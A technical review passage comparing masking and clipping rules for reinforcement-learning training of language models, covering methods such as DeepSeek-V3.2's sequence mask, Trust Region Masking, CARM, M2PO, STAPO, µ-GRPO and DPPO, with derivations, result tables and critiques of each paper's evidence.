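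The first two responses differ only in length, but a product rule keeps one and almost entirely removes the other. In the long response, a single token whose probabilities under the two policies differ by a factor of 10,000 moves the geometric mean by less than 0.001. A rule based on the mean therefore accepts that response, though it might reject a short one containing the same token. In the last row, every token's probability has changed tenfold, but the increases and decreases cancel, so the product and the geometric mean are both exactly 1.

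Even so, the geometric-mean version spread quickly. Liu and colleagues report that the verl library added it in October 2025 and that it fixed a crash in a training run on another engine two days later. They have since revised the post, limiting its claims to the runs that support them and correcting several derivations and readings of figures.

### DeepSeek's one-sided mask

The best-known use of the mean is in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the December report on an open-weight model from the company that introduced GRPO. Its Off-Policy Sequence Masking multiplies every token of response $i$ by

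$$M_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A_i<0 \ \text{ and } \ \dfrac1{|y_i|}\displaystyle\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y_{i,t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t})}>\delta\\[2ex]1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rule drops a failed response if the current policy assigns it a much lower probability than the inference engine did when sampling it. Because the sampling probability comes directly from the inference engine, the rule responds to staleness and mismatch together.

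*DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that the mask should be restricted to failures because a model learns most from its own mistakes, while mistakes it would now hardly ever make can mislead or destabilise it. The mathematics of the update also supports this restriction. Penalising an improbable response makes it even less probable, and log-probability has no lower limit, whereas reinforcing one makes it more probable, which shrinks its gradients. When the sequence mask removes a failed response, it also removes tokens that clipping would keep, including any with a high ratio, whose weight PPO does not limit in failed responses.

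The restriction can unbalance the update. Suppose a group of eight has two correct responses with advantages of +1.73 each and six wrong ones with advantages of −0.58 each, which sum to zero. If the mask drops two of the wrong responses, the remaining advantages sum to +1.15, and the update favours the kept responses on balance, whatever their quality. The effect is small when the mask removes few responses.

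When the mask removes many responses, the effect may be serious. In *CARM*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model using a different response score from DeepSeek's. They compared masking every response above the threshold with masking only the failed ones. Accuracy on three years of AIME problems was 75.6% with the full mask, 60.3% with the one-sided mask and 70.4% with no sequence mask. On a coding benchmark, the one-sided mask scored 42.2%, below the full mask's 50.6% but above the 38.5% reached without a mask. Because the threshold also differed from DeepSeek's, the experiment tests the one-sidedness and not DeepSeek's rule as a whole. *DeepSeek-V3.2* credits that rule with stabilising some runs that were otherwise unstable.

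Implementation details can change what the rule measures. The training framework Swift offers the same mask, off by default. If the inference engine's probabilities are missing, Swift uses those the training engine computed before the update. The mask then detects only staleness, not mismatch between the engines.

### When token ratios are good enough

In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, also from December 2025, the Qwen team partly defended the token-level objective as a first-order approximation to the exact one.

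Writing $\rho_t=1+e_t$ in the product $\rho(y)$ shows what the approximation leaves out when the policies differ slightly:

$$\prod_t(1+e_t)=1+\sum_t e_t+\sum_{s<t}e_s e_t+\dots$$

The token-level objective drops every term after the first sum. If two tokens each have a ratio of 1.1, the exact weight is 1.21 and the approximation is 1.20. With 100 such tokens, the exact weight is 13,780, as in the earlier example, and the approximation is 11.

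The approximation is therefore good when the engines agree closely and the policy has moved little since sampling. Zheng and colleagues use these two conditions to explain why several known remedies work. Importance weights are part of the approximation, clipping limits staleness, and replaying expert choices helps with both conditions in a mixture-of-experts model. The drawback of replay is that it trains the model with experts it would not have chosen itself. Their experiments fit this account. Replay brought no gain with one update per batch, where there was no staleness to reduce, but training without it collapsed early with two or more.

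According to Zheng and colleagues, dividing by response length breaks the approximation because the gradient no longer matches the exact one even when the policies are identical. GSPO's gradient contains the same division, so the argument also applies to it. Zheng and colleagues had proposed clipping whole responses in July, but in these experiments they clipped single tokens, remarked that this worked decently, and left a comparison of masks to later work.

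### Bounds that grow with length

Under the first-order argument, small differences are harmless, but the argument sets no limit on their size. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, try to quantify that limit. They bound the token-level objective's error, which is the gap between the change in expected reward it predicts and the actual change.

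At each position the error depends on two things. One is how much the new policy's choice of token can change the expected reward, which is at most $2\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the largest total variation distance at any position, meaning half the sum of the absolute differences between the two next-token distributions. The other is how far the mixture of prefixes has shifted by then. Each earlier token can add up to $\epsilon$, so the shift at position $t$ is at most $(t-1)\epsilon$. Multiplying the two, with a further factor of 2 from the comparison of averages, and summing over positions gives

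$$|\text{Error}|\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}4(t-1)\epsilon^2=2T(T-1)\epsilon^2\le T(T-1)\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence at any position. This is the classical bound, and it grows with the square of the length.

Li and colleagues tighten it in two ways. The shift in prefixes can grow no faster than the square root of the position, if one derives it from the accumulated KL divergence. One can also replace it with the divergence between the two policies over whole responses, which may be small if they differ at only a few positions. Their example has 4,096 tokens, a largest KL divergence of 0.0001 per token, and a reward between 0 and 1:

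| Bound | Growth with length | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| Square-root shift | $T^{3/2}$ | 35.0 |
| Whole-response KL divergence of 0.01 | $T$ | 8.2 |
| Whole-response total variation of 0.05 | $T$ | 4.1 |

All of these depend on the largest divergence at any single token. An average can't replace it, because the average may be tiny even when the divergence at one position is large. Masking a token doesn't change it either, because the two policies still differ at that position whether or not its term is in the loss. Li and colleagues conclude that a trainer must drop the whole response. Their method, Trust Region Masking (TRM), keeps a response only if the KL divergence is at most $\delta$ at every position.

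The preprint describes the result as "the first non-vacuous monotonic improvement guarantees for long-horizon LLM-RL", a vacuous bound being one too loose to rule anything out. The abstract that Li and colleagues published at the ICML 2026 conference says only that TRM "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds". (The summary for lay readers on the same page is bolder, and says that TRM "completely eliminates training collapse".)

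The conference wording is more accurate. The preprint calls 1,677 vacuous because the reward cannot exceed 1, but that makes 4.1 vacuous too. If the total variation over whole responses is 0.05, expected reward can change by at most 0.05, so the best bound is about 80 times the largest possible change. The experiments use far looser thresholds than the example does. At $\delta=0.05$, the bound that depends on $\delta$ alone is about 2,600 for 4,096 tokens.

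A revised version of the preprint also acknowledges a logical problem. The guarantee requires the divergence to stay below $\delta$ in every context the model could reach, not only in the sampled ones. If this condition holds, the mask has nothing to remove, and if it fails, the bound doesn't apply. Li and colleagues therefore use the mask for two more modest purposes. The share of accepted responses serves as a test of the assumption, and they advise keeping that share above 70%. Dropping responses with extreme ratios also removes most of the noise from the update.

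Their experiments give evidence for the second job. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with vLLM and FSDP as the two engines. With PPO clipping, the gap between the engines grew sharply and the score on AIME 2025 fell rapidly. A limit of 0.05 on the largest divergence kept training stable, and so did a limit of 0.001 on the average. When they doubled these limits to 0.1 and 0.002, neither limit alone prevented collapse, but using both did. Combining them addresses both weaknesses in the table of constructed responses, because the limit on the maximum catches single outliers and the limit on the average catches gradual drift.

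The exact test needs the inference engine's full distribution at every position. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per entry, these distributions take up about 3 gigabytes for a response of 10,000 tokens. Li and colleagues suggest $\tfrac12(\log\rho_t)^2$ as a substitute that needs only the sampled token. With a threshold of 0.05, one token with a ratio outside 0.73 to 1.37 is enough to reject the response.

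### Do these masks favour short answers?

A limit on the maximum token value masks long responses more often, because one token over the limit is enough to mask the whole response. If each token exceeds the limit independently with probability $p$, a response of $T$ tokens is kept with probability $(1-p)^T$. At $p=0.0001$, the probability is 90% for 1,024 tokens, 66% for 4,096 and 19% for 16,384. Li and colleagues warn that this could train a model to give shorter and less thorough answers, and recommend tracking the acceptance rate by response length.

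Two proposed rules depend much less on response length. One averages $|\rho_t-1|$ over the response, giving more weight to early tokens because more text depends on them. The other, simpler rule uses an unweighted average, with a threshold between 0.03 and 0.10. Averaging can instead favour keeping longer responses, because a single outlier changes their average less.

So far, the case for a bias towards short answers rests more on this arithmetic than on measurement. The TRM experiments track the score and the gap between engines, but not answer length. A mask that removes long responses also doesn't necessarily make later ones shorter. If most of the long responses it removes are wrong, it also removes a penalty on length, as overlong filtering did in Skywork's runs. The effect depends on whether the mask removes long correct answers more often than long wrong ones, so experiments should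 split acceptance rates by reward as well as by length.

A separate length effect occurs in both GSPO and GRPO. Because they divide by $|y|$, a long wrong answer receives a weaker penalty per token than a short one. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) modifies GSPO to control how response length changes during training.

### Ratios that cancel

Zhang and colleagues address the last row of the table of constructed responses, where opposite changes cancel. Their mask, CARM, takes the absolute value of each log-ratio before averaging and keeps a response if

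$$\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_t|\log\rho_t|\Big)\le\tau$$

This is close to the plain average of $|\rho_t-1|$, because the two measures are nearly equal for ratios near 1. They differ greatly for a token that has become very unlikely. A ratio of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the first sum but only 1 to the sum of $|\rho_t-1|$.

A threshold of $\tau=1.02$ ensures that at most 8.9% of the tokens in an accepted response have ratios outside 0.8 to 1.28. But CARM is an average, so a long response with a single extreme token can still pass.

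Cancellation is common in real data. Zhang and colleagues applied both rules to 1,024 unfiltered responses, with thresholds of 1.005 for the geometric mean and 1.02 for CARM. Both rules accepted 160 responses, and both rejected 668. Another 195 passed only the geometric-mean rule, and one passed only CARM. In one of the 195, the average absolute log-ratio was almost ten times the absolute value of the signed average, and no token accounted for more than 0.43% of the total.

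They then trained models with each rule. The figures are average percentages over four benchmarks.

| Mask | 4B model, mathematics | 9B model, mathematics | 9B model, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond token clipping | 43.7 | 64.1 | 58.4 |
| IcePop | 36.9 | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| TRM | 54.8 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| Geometric mean | 61.6 | 67.3 | 65.3 |
| CARM | 63.5 | 70.4 | 68.3 |

All the sequence masks beat plain clipping. Compared with no extra mask, IcePop did worse on mathematics and much better on code, so the case for sequence masks over token masks depends on the task. CARM's lead over the geometric mean is modest and was reported by the group that designed CARM.

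Both masks removed more than half of all responses during the mathematics runs, 54.5% for CARM and 55.7% for the geometric mean on the smaller model. If generation takes 70% of training time, as it did in the DAPO setting of Yao and colleagues, over a third of training time is spent generating responses that the update never uses. TRM rejected even more, so its acceptance rate was far below the 70% that Li and colleagues recommend. The improvement guarantee therefore cannot explain why TRM beat plain clipping here. A less noisy update or the change in which responses the model learned from could explain it.

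## October 2025 to June 2026: experiments that locate the harmful tokens

Masking whole responses can stabilise a training run, but it discards thousands of tokens that may be harmless. Three groups tried to identify which tokens start a collapse. They trained models with a mask removed, narrowed or moved, and checked which runs failed.

### Stale data: learning thrives, then collapses

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, trained models on rollouts that were at least 256 updates old. Such delays can arise when a model learns to use tools. If generating and scoring a batch takes two hours and an update takes a minute, the model will have gone through 120 updates before the batch is ready.

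In their setup, a buffer holds each rollout for 256 updates before the trainer uses it once. For the first 256 updates, all the data comes from the base model. GRPO with the usual clipping bounds learned more slowly on this stale data than on fresh data and ended with lower accuracy. Either old rollouts contain less useful information, or clipping discards the useful information they contain.

Zheng and colleagues removed clipping altogether. On the same stale data, the unclipped runs at first did much better than the clipped ones, and some kept pace with training on fresh data. The unclipped runs then collapsed. Clipping was therefore preventing a collapse, but it also kept the model from learning much of what it could have learned.

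They also examined 90 million tokens from a stale run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The further a token's ratio was from 1, the higher the average entropy at its position. The tokens that GRPO clipped most often included "First", "Thus" and "verify", which resemble the forking tokens in the 80/20 result. The link between ratio and entropy is partly arithmetic, since a token with a probability near 1 cannot become much more likely. The early success of the unclipped runs is better evidence that the clipped tokens were useful.

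In the 2026 conference version, Zheng and colleagues attribute that success to the unclipped update being unbiased, and argue that the run eventually fails because the update's variance grows. But their argument leaves out the probability of the prefix, so the update is unbiased only for the substitute objective, which may be far from the true one after 256 updates.

### A limit on the batch average

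Their method, M2PO, replaces the fixed clipping interval with a limit on the average squared log-ratio,

$$\hat M_2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\log r_i)^2$$

where $r_i$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Squaring stops increases and decreases from cancelling. The mask works as follows:

1. The trainer selects the tokens that PPO could clip, which are those with a positive advantage and a ratio above 1, or a negative advantage and a ratio below 1.
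2. It computes $\hat M_2$ over these tokens.
3. While the result exceeds 0.04, it masks the token with the largest squared log-ratio and computes the average again.

Suppose 1,000 tokens have positive advantages, 900 with a ratio of 1.1 and 100 with a ratio of 1.5. PPO clips the 100 tokens with the higher ratio, while M2PO keeps all 1,000 because $\hat M_2$ is 0.025, below its limit of 0.04. If one more token has a ratio of 100, $\hat M_2$ rises to 0.046, and M2PO masks only that token. The limit corresponds to a typical ratio of about 0.82 or 1.22, close to PPO's bounds, but it applies to the batch as a whole. M2PO still divides the loss by the total number of tokens, including masked ones, so masking doesn't give the remaining tokens more weight.

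The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, stale data | M2PO, stale data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

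M2PO usually recovered more accuracy than GRPO lost on stale data, and otherwise recovered nearly all of it. On the 32-billion-parameter model, M2PO masked 0.06% of tokens, while GRPO clipped 1.22%. The accuracy scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which would hide a late collapse, but the training curves for the largest model stay steady for about 4,000 updates. Where M2PO on stale data beats GRPO on fresh data, part of the gain may come from clipping less, which could also help on fresh data.

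Existing alternatives did worse at this staleness. On the Llama model, CISPO and TOPR broke down early, while GSPO stayed stable but lost about as much accuracy as GRPO. Adding truncated importance sampling to GRPO didn't solve the problem, because it corrects for the mismatch between the training and inference engines and not for the age of the data.

M2PO shows that a trainer can mask very few tokens and still avoid collapse, but not that those tokens cause collapse, because masking a token also stops the trainer from pushing its probability any further.

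### One token in ten thousand

Liu, He and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful tokens in *STAPO* using almost fresh data, with four updates per batch. They worried mainly about entropy, which collapsed under GRPO and often grew out of control under two newer methods. They blame "spurious tokens", which contribute little to a correct response but receive its full reward. By their count, these make up about 0.01% of all tokens.

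Their derivation starts from the same formula for the length of a token's gradient that Xue and colleagues used. The sum of squared probabilities in it is the chance that two independent samples from the distribution are the same token. Its negative logarithm, known as the Rényi entropy of order 2, never exceeds the ordinary entropy $H$, so the sum is at least $e^{-H}$. With $\pi(y)$ for the token's probability and $w$ for its ratio times its advantage, this gives

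$$\|g\|^2\ge w^2\big(1-2\pi(y)+e^{-H}\big)$$

The paper's upper bound on the gradient also falls as entropy rises, so the gradient is largest when the model is confident but samples an improbable token.

However, entropy makes only a modest difference. For a token with a probability near zero, the gradient's length lies between $|w|$ and $1.41\,|w|$ whatever the entropy. Liu and colleagues measured an average gradient only 16.7% larger for spurious tokens than for probable tokens at uncertain positions.

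Singling out these tokens therefore needs two further arguments. Reinforcing an improbable token raises entropy, and the 80/20 result suggests that there is little to learn where the model is already confident. Liu and colleagues sort tokens into eight groups by probability, entropy and the sign of the advantage. Only improbable tokens in correct responses, at positions where the model is confident, have large gradients, raise entropy and offer little to learn.

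This treats rising entropy as harmful, which makes sense in runs where entropy explodes. Under plain GRPO, entropy tends to collapse, and the same updates would counteract that. STARE even strengthens the updates of surprising tokens in correct responses when entropy is too low.

### The exact mask

In the latest version, from May 2026, the mask is

$$m_{i,t}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A_i>0,\ \ \pi(y_{i,t})<0.002\ \text{ and }\ H_{i,t}<\tau_h\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

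The threshold $\tau_h$ is the 75th percentile of entropy among the improbable tokens in correct responses. About three quarters of those tokens therefore fall below it, however confident the model was at their positions. The February version set the threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy in each mini-batch.

The loss then averages over the remaining tokens:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i,t}m_{i,t}\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},0.8,1.28)\,A_i\big)}{\sum_{i,t}m_{i,t}}\right]$$

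Masking one token in 10,000 raises the weight of the others by only 0.01%, so this change to the denominator can hardly explain the results.

Some of the masked tokens are mistakes. In one correct response, the model wrote that 6901 = 67 × 103 − 1, although 67 × 103 is exactly 6901. It had given the minus sign a probability of 0.02%. Other masked tokens are harmless. In another response, the model wrote that ferry lines must be "broken", a word with a probability of 0.05%, where it would usually have written "removed". The most frequently masked tokens also include "Wait" and "But", which are valuable according to the 80/20 study and MiniMax. The mask selects unusual tokens, and Liu and colleagues assumed that these were useless without measuring whether individual tokens contributed to the answer.

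### What STAPO improves

The cleanest control is JustRL, which combines GRPO with DAPO's higher upper bound and an average over all tokens. STAPO adds the mask to JustRL. The February version reports these averages, in percent, over six mathematics benchmarks. "Full" means sampling from the model's whole distribution. "Restricted" means sampling at a temperature of 0.7 from only the most likely tokens, which together hold 90% of the probability.

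| Base model | JustRL, full | STAPO, full | JustRL, restricted | STAPO, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.2 | 38.2 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.7 | 58.8 | 56.1 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.7 | 64.4 | 67.1 | 68.7 |

The gain is 8 to 9 points with full sampling but only 1.6 to 3.8 with restricted sampling. Much of the larger gain comes from the model picking very unlikely tokens less often, which a user can also achieve at test time by restricting sampling, without retraining. The gain under restricted sampling is therefore better evidence that the mask improved reasoning.

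In February, Liu and colleagues reported an average gain of 7.13% for STAPO. This is the mean of its relative leads over the best competing method at each model size, which were 13.5%, 2.0% and 5.9% with full sampling. In the May version, they report average gains of 11.49% for full sampling and 3.73% for restricted sampling. February's table already implied 3.7% for restricted sampling, so that result barely changed. Because the averages are calculated in the same way, the rise from 7.13% to 11.49% comes from different scores with full sampling. The entropy threshold also changed between the versions, but this alone doesn't show that the new threshold caused the rise.

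The ablations support masking only a narrow set of tokens. Masking all improbable tokens, regardless of entropy, gave lower scores than the baseline at every model size, and the May version reports that it caused entropy to collapse. Masking only the improbable tokens at high-entropy positions did little harm to the two larger models but severely degraded the smallest. Raising the probability limit from 0.002 to 0.2 lowered the smallest model's score on AIME 2024 from 17.4% to 7.2%.

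It remains unclear how so few tokens can have such a large effect. By the formula in STARE, reinforcing a token of probability 0.001 when the only alternative has probability 0.999 raises entropy at that position by 0.014 per unit of step and advantage, compared with 0.356 for a token of probability 0.1. The effect must therefore accumulate over many updates or spread to other positions through the model's shared weights. Liu and colleagues' theorem only bounds the size of gradients. Their evidence that about 0.01% of tokens drive the instability comes from the training runs, although they write in the February abstract that they "prove" it.

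### Five masks at much greater staleness

Tian and colleagues saw the same pattern in runs with 1,024 updates on each batch of rollouts. Standard clipping limited learning, and the loose bounds of 0 and 5 led to collapse. They then investigated which tokens had to be masked to prevent the collapse.

Because falling ratios among tokens with negative advantages had been the warning sign, they defined a trigger as any token in a failed response whose ratio has dropped below 0.0001. Using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the loose bounds, they compared five masks, all of which leave successful responses alone:

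| What the mask removes from a failed response with a trigger | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Collapse |
| All trigger tokens | Collapse |
| Tokens after the first trigger, except further triggers | Stable |
| All tokens after the first trigger | Stable |
| The whole response | Stable |

The third mask keeps every trigger token in the loss, and training remains stable. The extreme tokens that a ratio-based mask normally targets therefore do not cause most of the instability.

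This makes sense given the size of their gradients. With a negative advantage, the loose bounds leave a token's gradient term at $r_t\,A\,s_t$, where $s_t$ is the score. If $r_t$ is below 0.0001, the term is almost zero even without a mask. The tokens that follow may have ratios near 1, and their gradients would then be of normal size.

### Why later tokens inherit the problem

Those later tokens should have tiny weights too. Let

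$$R_{t-1}=\prod_{j=1}^{t-1}r_j=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{<t}\mid x)}{\beta(y_{<t}\mid x)}$$

be the probability of the prefix under the current policy divided by its probability under $\beta$, the policy that sampled the response. GRPO's weight $r_t$ leaves this factor out. With the prefix included, the weight would be $R_{t-1}r_t$. Once a trigger occurs, its ratio is a factor in every later $R_{t-1}$.

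Suppose the sampling policy gave the first token of a failed response a probability of 0.2, and the current policy gives it 0.00001. Both policies give the second token 0.5. The weights are then:

| Token | Own ratio | Prefix ratio | Weight in GRPO | Weight with the prefix included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00005 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Second | 1 | 0.00005 | 1 | 0.00005 |

GRPO weights the second token 20,000 times too heavily. It keeps changing how the model would continue a text that the model would now almost never write. Because all positions share the same parameters, this change can also affect texts that the model does write.

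Tian and colleagues also prove that a small share of such tokens can imply a large mismatch. If a share $m$ of the trained tokens follows prefixes whose probability has on average fallen to a fraction $r$ of its old value, the chi-square divergence between the old and new distributions of prefixes is at least

$$\frac{m(1-r)^2}{r}$$

With 1% of tokens and $r=0.0001$, this is about 100, even if each of those tokens has a ratio of 1. The theorem measures the mismatch but doesn't prove that it causes collapse. In the theorem's two-token example, the second token has a probability of 1 under both policies, so its own gradient is zero and it could not cause harm.

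The masking experiment is stronger evidence, but it lacks a useful control. Masking the later tokens removes many negative updates of normal size, while masking the triggers removes almost none. A run that masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens from failed responses would show whether the later tokens' position after a trigger matters, or whether training had too many negative updates.

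### The resulting rule and its cost

The resulting method, µ-GRPO, combines the clipping bounds of 0 and 5 with a veto that drops a failed response if any token's ratio is below 0.0001. DeepSeek-V3.2's mask also applies only to failed responses, but it uses an average over the response instead of a single token. Another method, CPPO, limits how much each prefix can drift. In the final setup, removing only the later tokens gave 47.9% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for removing whole responses.

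Training alternates between generating a very large set of rollouts and making 1,024 updates on it. A run of 4,096 updates therefore needs four rounds of generation, compared with 1,024 for GRPO with four updates per batch. The trainer copies weights to the inference engine less often, and generation can use GPU memory that would otherwise hold the training state.

The table shows average percent accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and total training time in hours. M2PO and µ-GRPO both made 1,024 updates per set of rollouts.

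| Model | GRPO, 4 updates | M2PO | µ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 (22.7 h) | 21.4 (21.3 h) | 22.9 (18.6 h) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 (23.7 h) | 46.8 (20.2 h) | 48.0 (18.1 h) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5 (20.5 h) | 28.1 (24.2 h) | 29.7 (12.4 h) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3 (58.2 h) | 50.1 (49.7 h) | 48.2 (25.9 h) |
| DeepSeek-7B (distilled from R1) | 66.1 (61.9 h) | 67.8 (68.3 h) | 68.6 (51.3 h) |

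µ-GRPO equalled or beat GRPO on four of the five models. The exception was Qwen3-8B-Base, where it scored 2.1 points lower. This was also the model with the largest saving, so the average speed-up of 1.53 times overstates what a trainer can expect without losing accuracy. On the other four models the average is about 1.35. The better-known figure of 2.2 times is how much sooner µ-GRPO reached GRPO's accuracy on DeepSeek-7B.

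The share of tokens the veto removed may help explain what went wrong on Qwen3-8B-Base. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this share fell from 15% in the first stage to below 0.4% in the later ones. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it fell from 3.8% to 0.8%, then rose to 4.7% by the last stage. The policy may have kept drifting too far from its data, and the veto may have removed updates that the model needed.

A veto that is too broad impairs learning. Raising the threshold from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered the average score on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.0% to 45.2%. Lowering it instead to 0.000001 made little difference.

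The method also worked outside mathematics. On coding problems, µ-GRPO scored 38.6% and GRPO 39.3%, while training time fell from 98.9 to 45.7 hours.

### Two different failures

STAPO masks tokens only in successful responses, while µ-GRPO's veto acts only on failed ones. The training conditions suggest that the two groups were explaining different collapses, so both explanations could be right. When Tian and colleagues ran µ-GRPO with four updates per batch, the number that Liu and colleagues used, the veto never removed a token. The models differed, but it is unlikely that unreachable prefixes caused the rising entropy in the STAPO runs.

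The masks also detect different tokens. On the first update after sampling, every update ratio is 1, so neither M2PO nor the veto can detect a spurious token, however improbable it is, but STAPO can mask it immediately. On very stale data, the veto stopped the collapse while leaving every spurious token in the loss, so that collapse didn't depend on spurious tokens.

Successful responses can also harm training when data is stale. In µ-GRPO, the upper clipping bound affects only tokens with positive advantages, and removing it lowered the average score from 48.0% to 43.6% even with the veto in place. The experiment with five masks kept this bound at 5 throughout, so it could not have detected harm from those tokens.

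M2PO seems harder to reconcile with µ-GRPO. It masks single tokens, yet it performed well even at 1,024 updates, where masking only the triggers failed. The difference is probably timing. Over many updates, the ratio of a token in a failed response falls gradually from 1 towards 0.0001. M2PO can mask the token at a ratio of 0.3, while its gradient is still large enough to push its probability down further. The trigger mask acts only after the token has become almost impossible, when the model will almost never generate the text that follows it. PPO's lower bound of 0.8 also acts early, but Tian and colleagues had removed it, so they identified the tokens that do the damage when nothing limits how far the probability of a failed response can fall.

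The three studies still differ in how they treat improbable tokens. M2PO is designed to keep as many unusual tokens as possible, while STAPO removes most of the improbable ones in correct responses, including some instances of "Wait" and "But". Applying M2PO's mask to STAPO's almost fresh data, with and without the spurious tokens, would test whether those tokens are worth keeping.

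## February to September 2026: thresholds that adapt to each token's probability

Most of the masks so far compare a probability ratio with fixed bounds, but the same ratio can reflect a tiny difference in probability for a rare token and a large one for a common token. Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the training engine gives it 0.001. The probabilities differ by only 0.0009, but the mismatch ratio is 10, which is outside IcePop's band of 0.5 to 5, so IcePop removes the token. If the inference engine gives another token 0.9 and the training engine gives it 0.5, the probabilities differ by 0.4, but IcePop keeps the token because the ratio is 0.56.

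The binary KL divergence captures this difference. It treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. For probabilities $p$ and $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}_B(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This value, calculated from the training engine to the inference engine, is 0.0014 for the first token and 0.51 for the second, about 360 times as large.

### A divergence instead of a ratio

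PPO's clipping has the same weakness. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, start from the total variation (TV) distance between the policy $\mu$ that sampled the data and the current policy $\pi$:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mu}\left|\frac{\pi(v)}{\mu(v)}-1\right|$$

PPO computes the quantity inside this average for one sampled token, so in effect it estimates the distance from a single draw. Suppose two tokens had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at sampling and now have 0.8 and 0.2. The TV distance is 0.1 whichever token the model sampled, but the ratio is 0.89 for the common token, inside PPO's interval of 0.8 to 1.2, and 2 for the rare token, outside it. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this makes the trust region PPO actually enforces sensitive to sampling noise.

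Qi and colleagues' method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), replaces PPO's test with

$$M_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A\,(\rho_t-1)>0\ \text{ and }\ D_t>\delta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$\rho_t$ is the token's current training probability divided by the probability the inference engine recorded, so it reflects both staleness and mismatch. As in PPO, the first condition keeps any update that would move the token back towards its old probability. $D_t$ is the divergence between the two next-token distributions.

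Computing $D_t$ over the whole vocabulary would take too much memory, so DPPO approximates it. The binary version needs only the sampled token's probabilities under $\pi$ and $\mu$, and uses either $|\pi-\mu|$ or $\mathrm{KL}_B(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$. The top-K version tracks the 20 most likely tokens and the sampled one, and groups the rest into a single bucket. Both give a lower bound on the true divergence, and the binary version misses any probability that moves between unsampled tokens.

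The next table applies the paper's thresholds, 0.2 for TV and 0.05 for KL, to four tokens. For each token, the advantage would push the probability further in the direction it has already moved.

| Probability at sampling | Current probability | Ratio | PPO | Binary TV | Binary KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | Mask | 0.0099, keep | 0.0095, keep |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | Keep | 0.19, keep | 0.18, mask |
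| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | Mask | 0.40, mask | 0.37, mask |
| 0.10 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | Mask | 0.10, keep | 1.06, mask |

The first two rows are Qi and colleagues' examples of a harmless change and a dangerous one, which the TV version narrowly fails to mask. The TV version limits the absolute change in a token's probability, whereas PPO limits the relative change, as *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) points out. With a threshold of 0.2, the TV version can therefore never mask a token whose probability falls from a starting value below 0.2. The last row shows such a token, which would count as a trigger in the µ-GRPO experiments on very stale data. The KL version is safer in this case.

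Qi and colleagues support DPPO with a new bound on the error of the token-level objective. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most four times the expected sum of the TV distances along a response. If the average distance is 0.001, the bound is 40 for a response of 10,000 tokens, although the reward can change by at most 1. The bound also shares a limitation with those behind Trust Region Masking, because masking a token does not change the divergence at its position. The evidence for DPPO therefore comes from its experiments.

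### Which updates caused the collapse

Qi and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% training accuracy. DPPO came close, whether it used TV or KL. Importance sampling without a mask collapsed as the gap between the engines grew, whether or not the importance weights were capped.

The reference point for the trust region also affected stability. Many trainers measure the policy's movement from probabilities that the training engine recomputes before the update. A PPO variant that did this collapsed, and so did DPPO's KL version when Qi and colleagues switched it to the same reference. Using the inference engine's recorded probabilities instead avoids the recomputation, which they estimate saves about a quarter of the training compute.

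They then searched for the smallest mask that would prevent the collapse. The mask they found removes a token in a failed response if the token's probability has fallen by at least 0.5 since sampling. At most 0.5% of updates met this condition, but masking them stabilised training. A threshold of 0.8 masked too few tokens, and the threshold of 0.5 failed when they measured the fall from recomputed probabilities.

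A token's probability can fall that far only if the model sampled it with a probability of at least 0.5, so the mask removes high-probability tokens from failed responses. STAPO does almost the opposite, removing improbable tokens from successful responses. Qi and colleagues suggest that penalising a high-probability token can damage what the model has already learned. They also note that rewards became more erratic as the share of these updates rose, and they treat this as evidence that the updates cause instability. The masking runs are more convincing evidence than this correlation, which could run either way because an unstable policy will also produce larger drops in probability.

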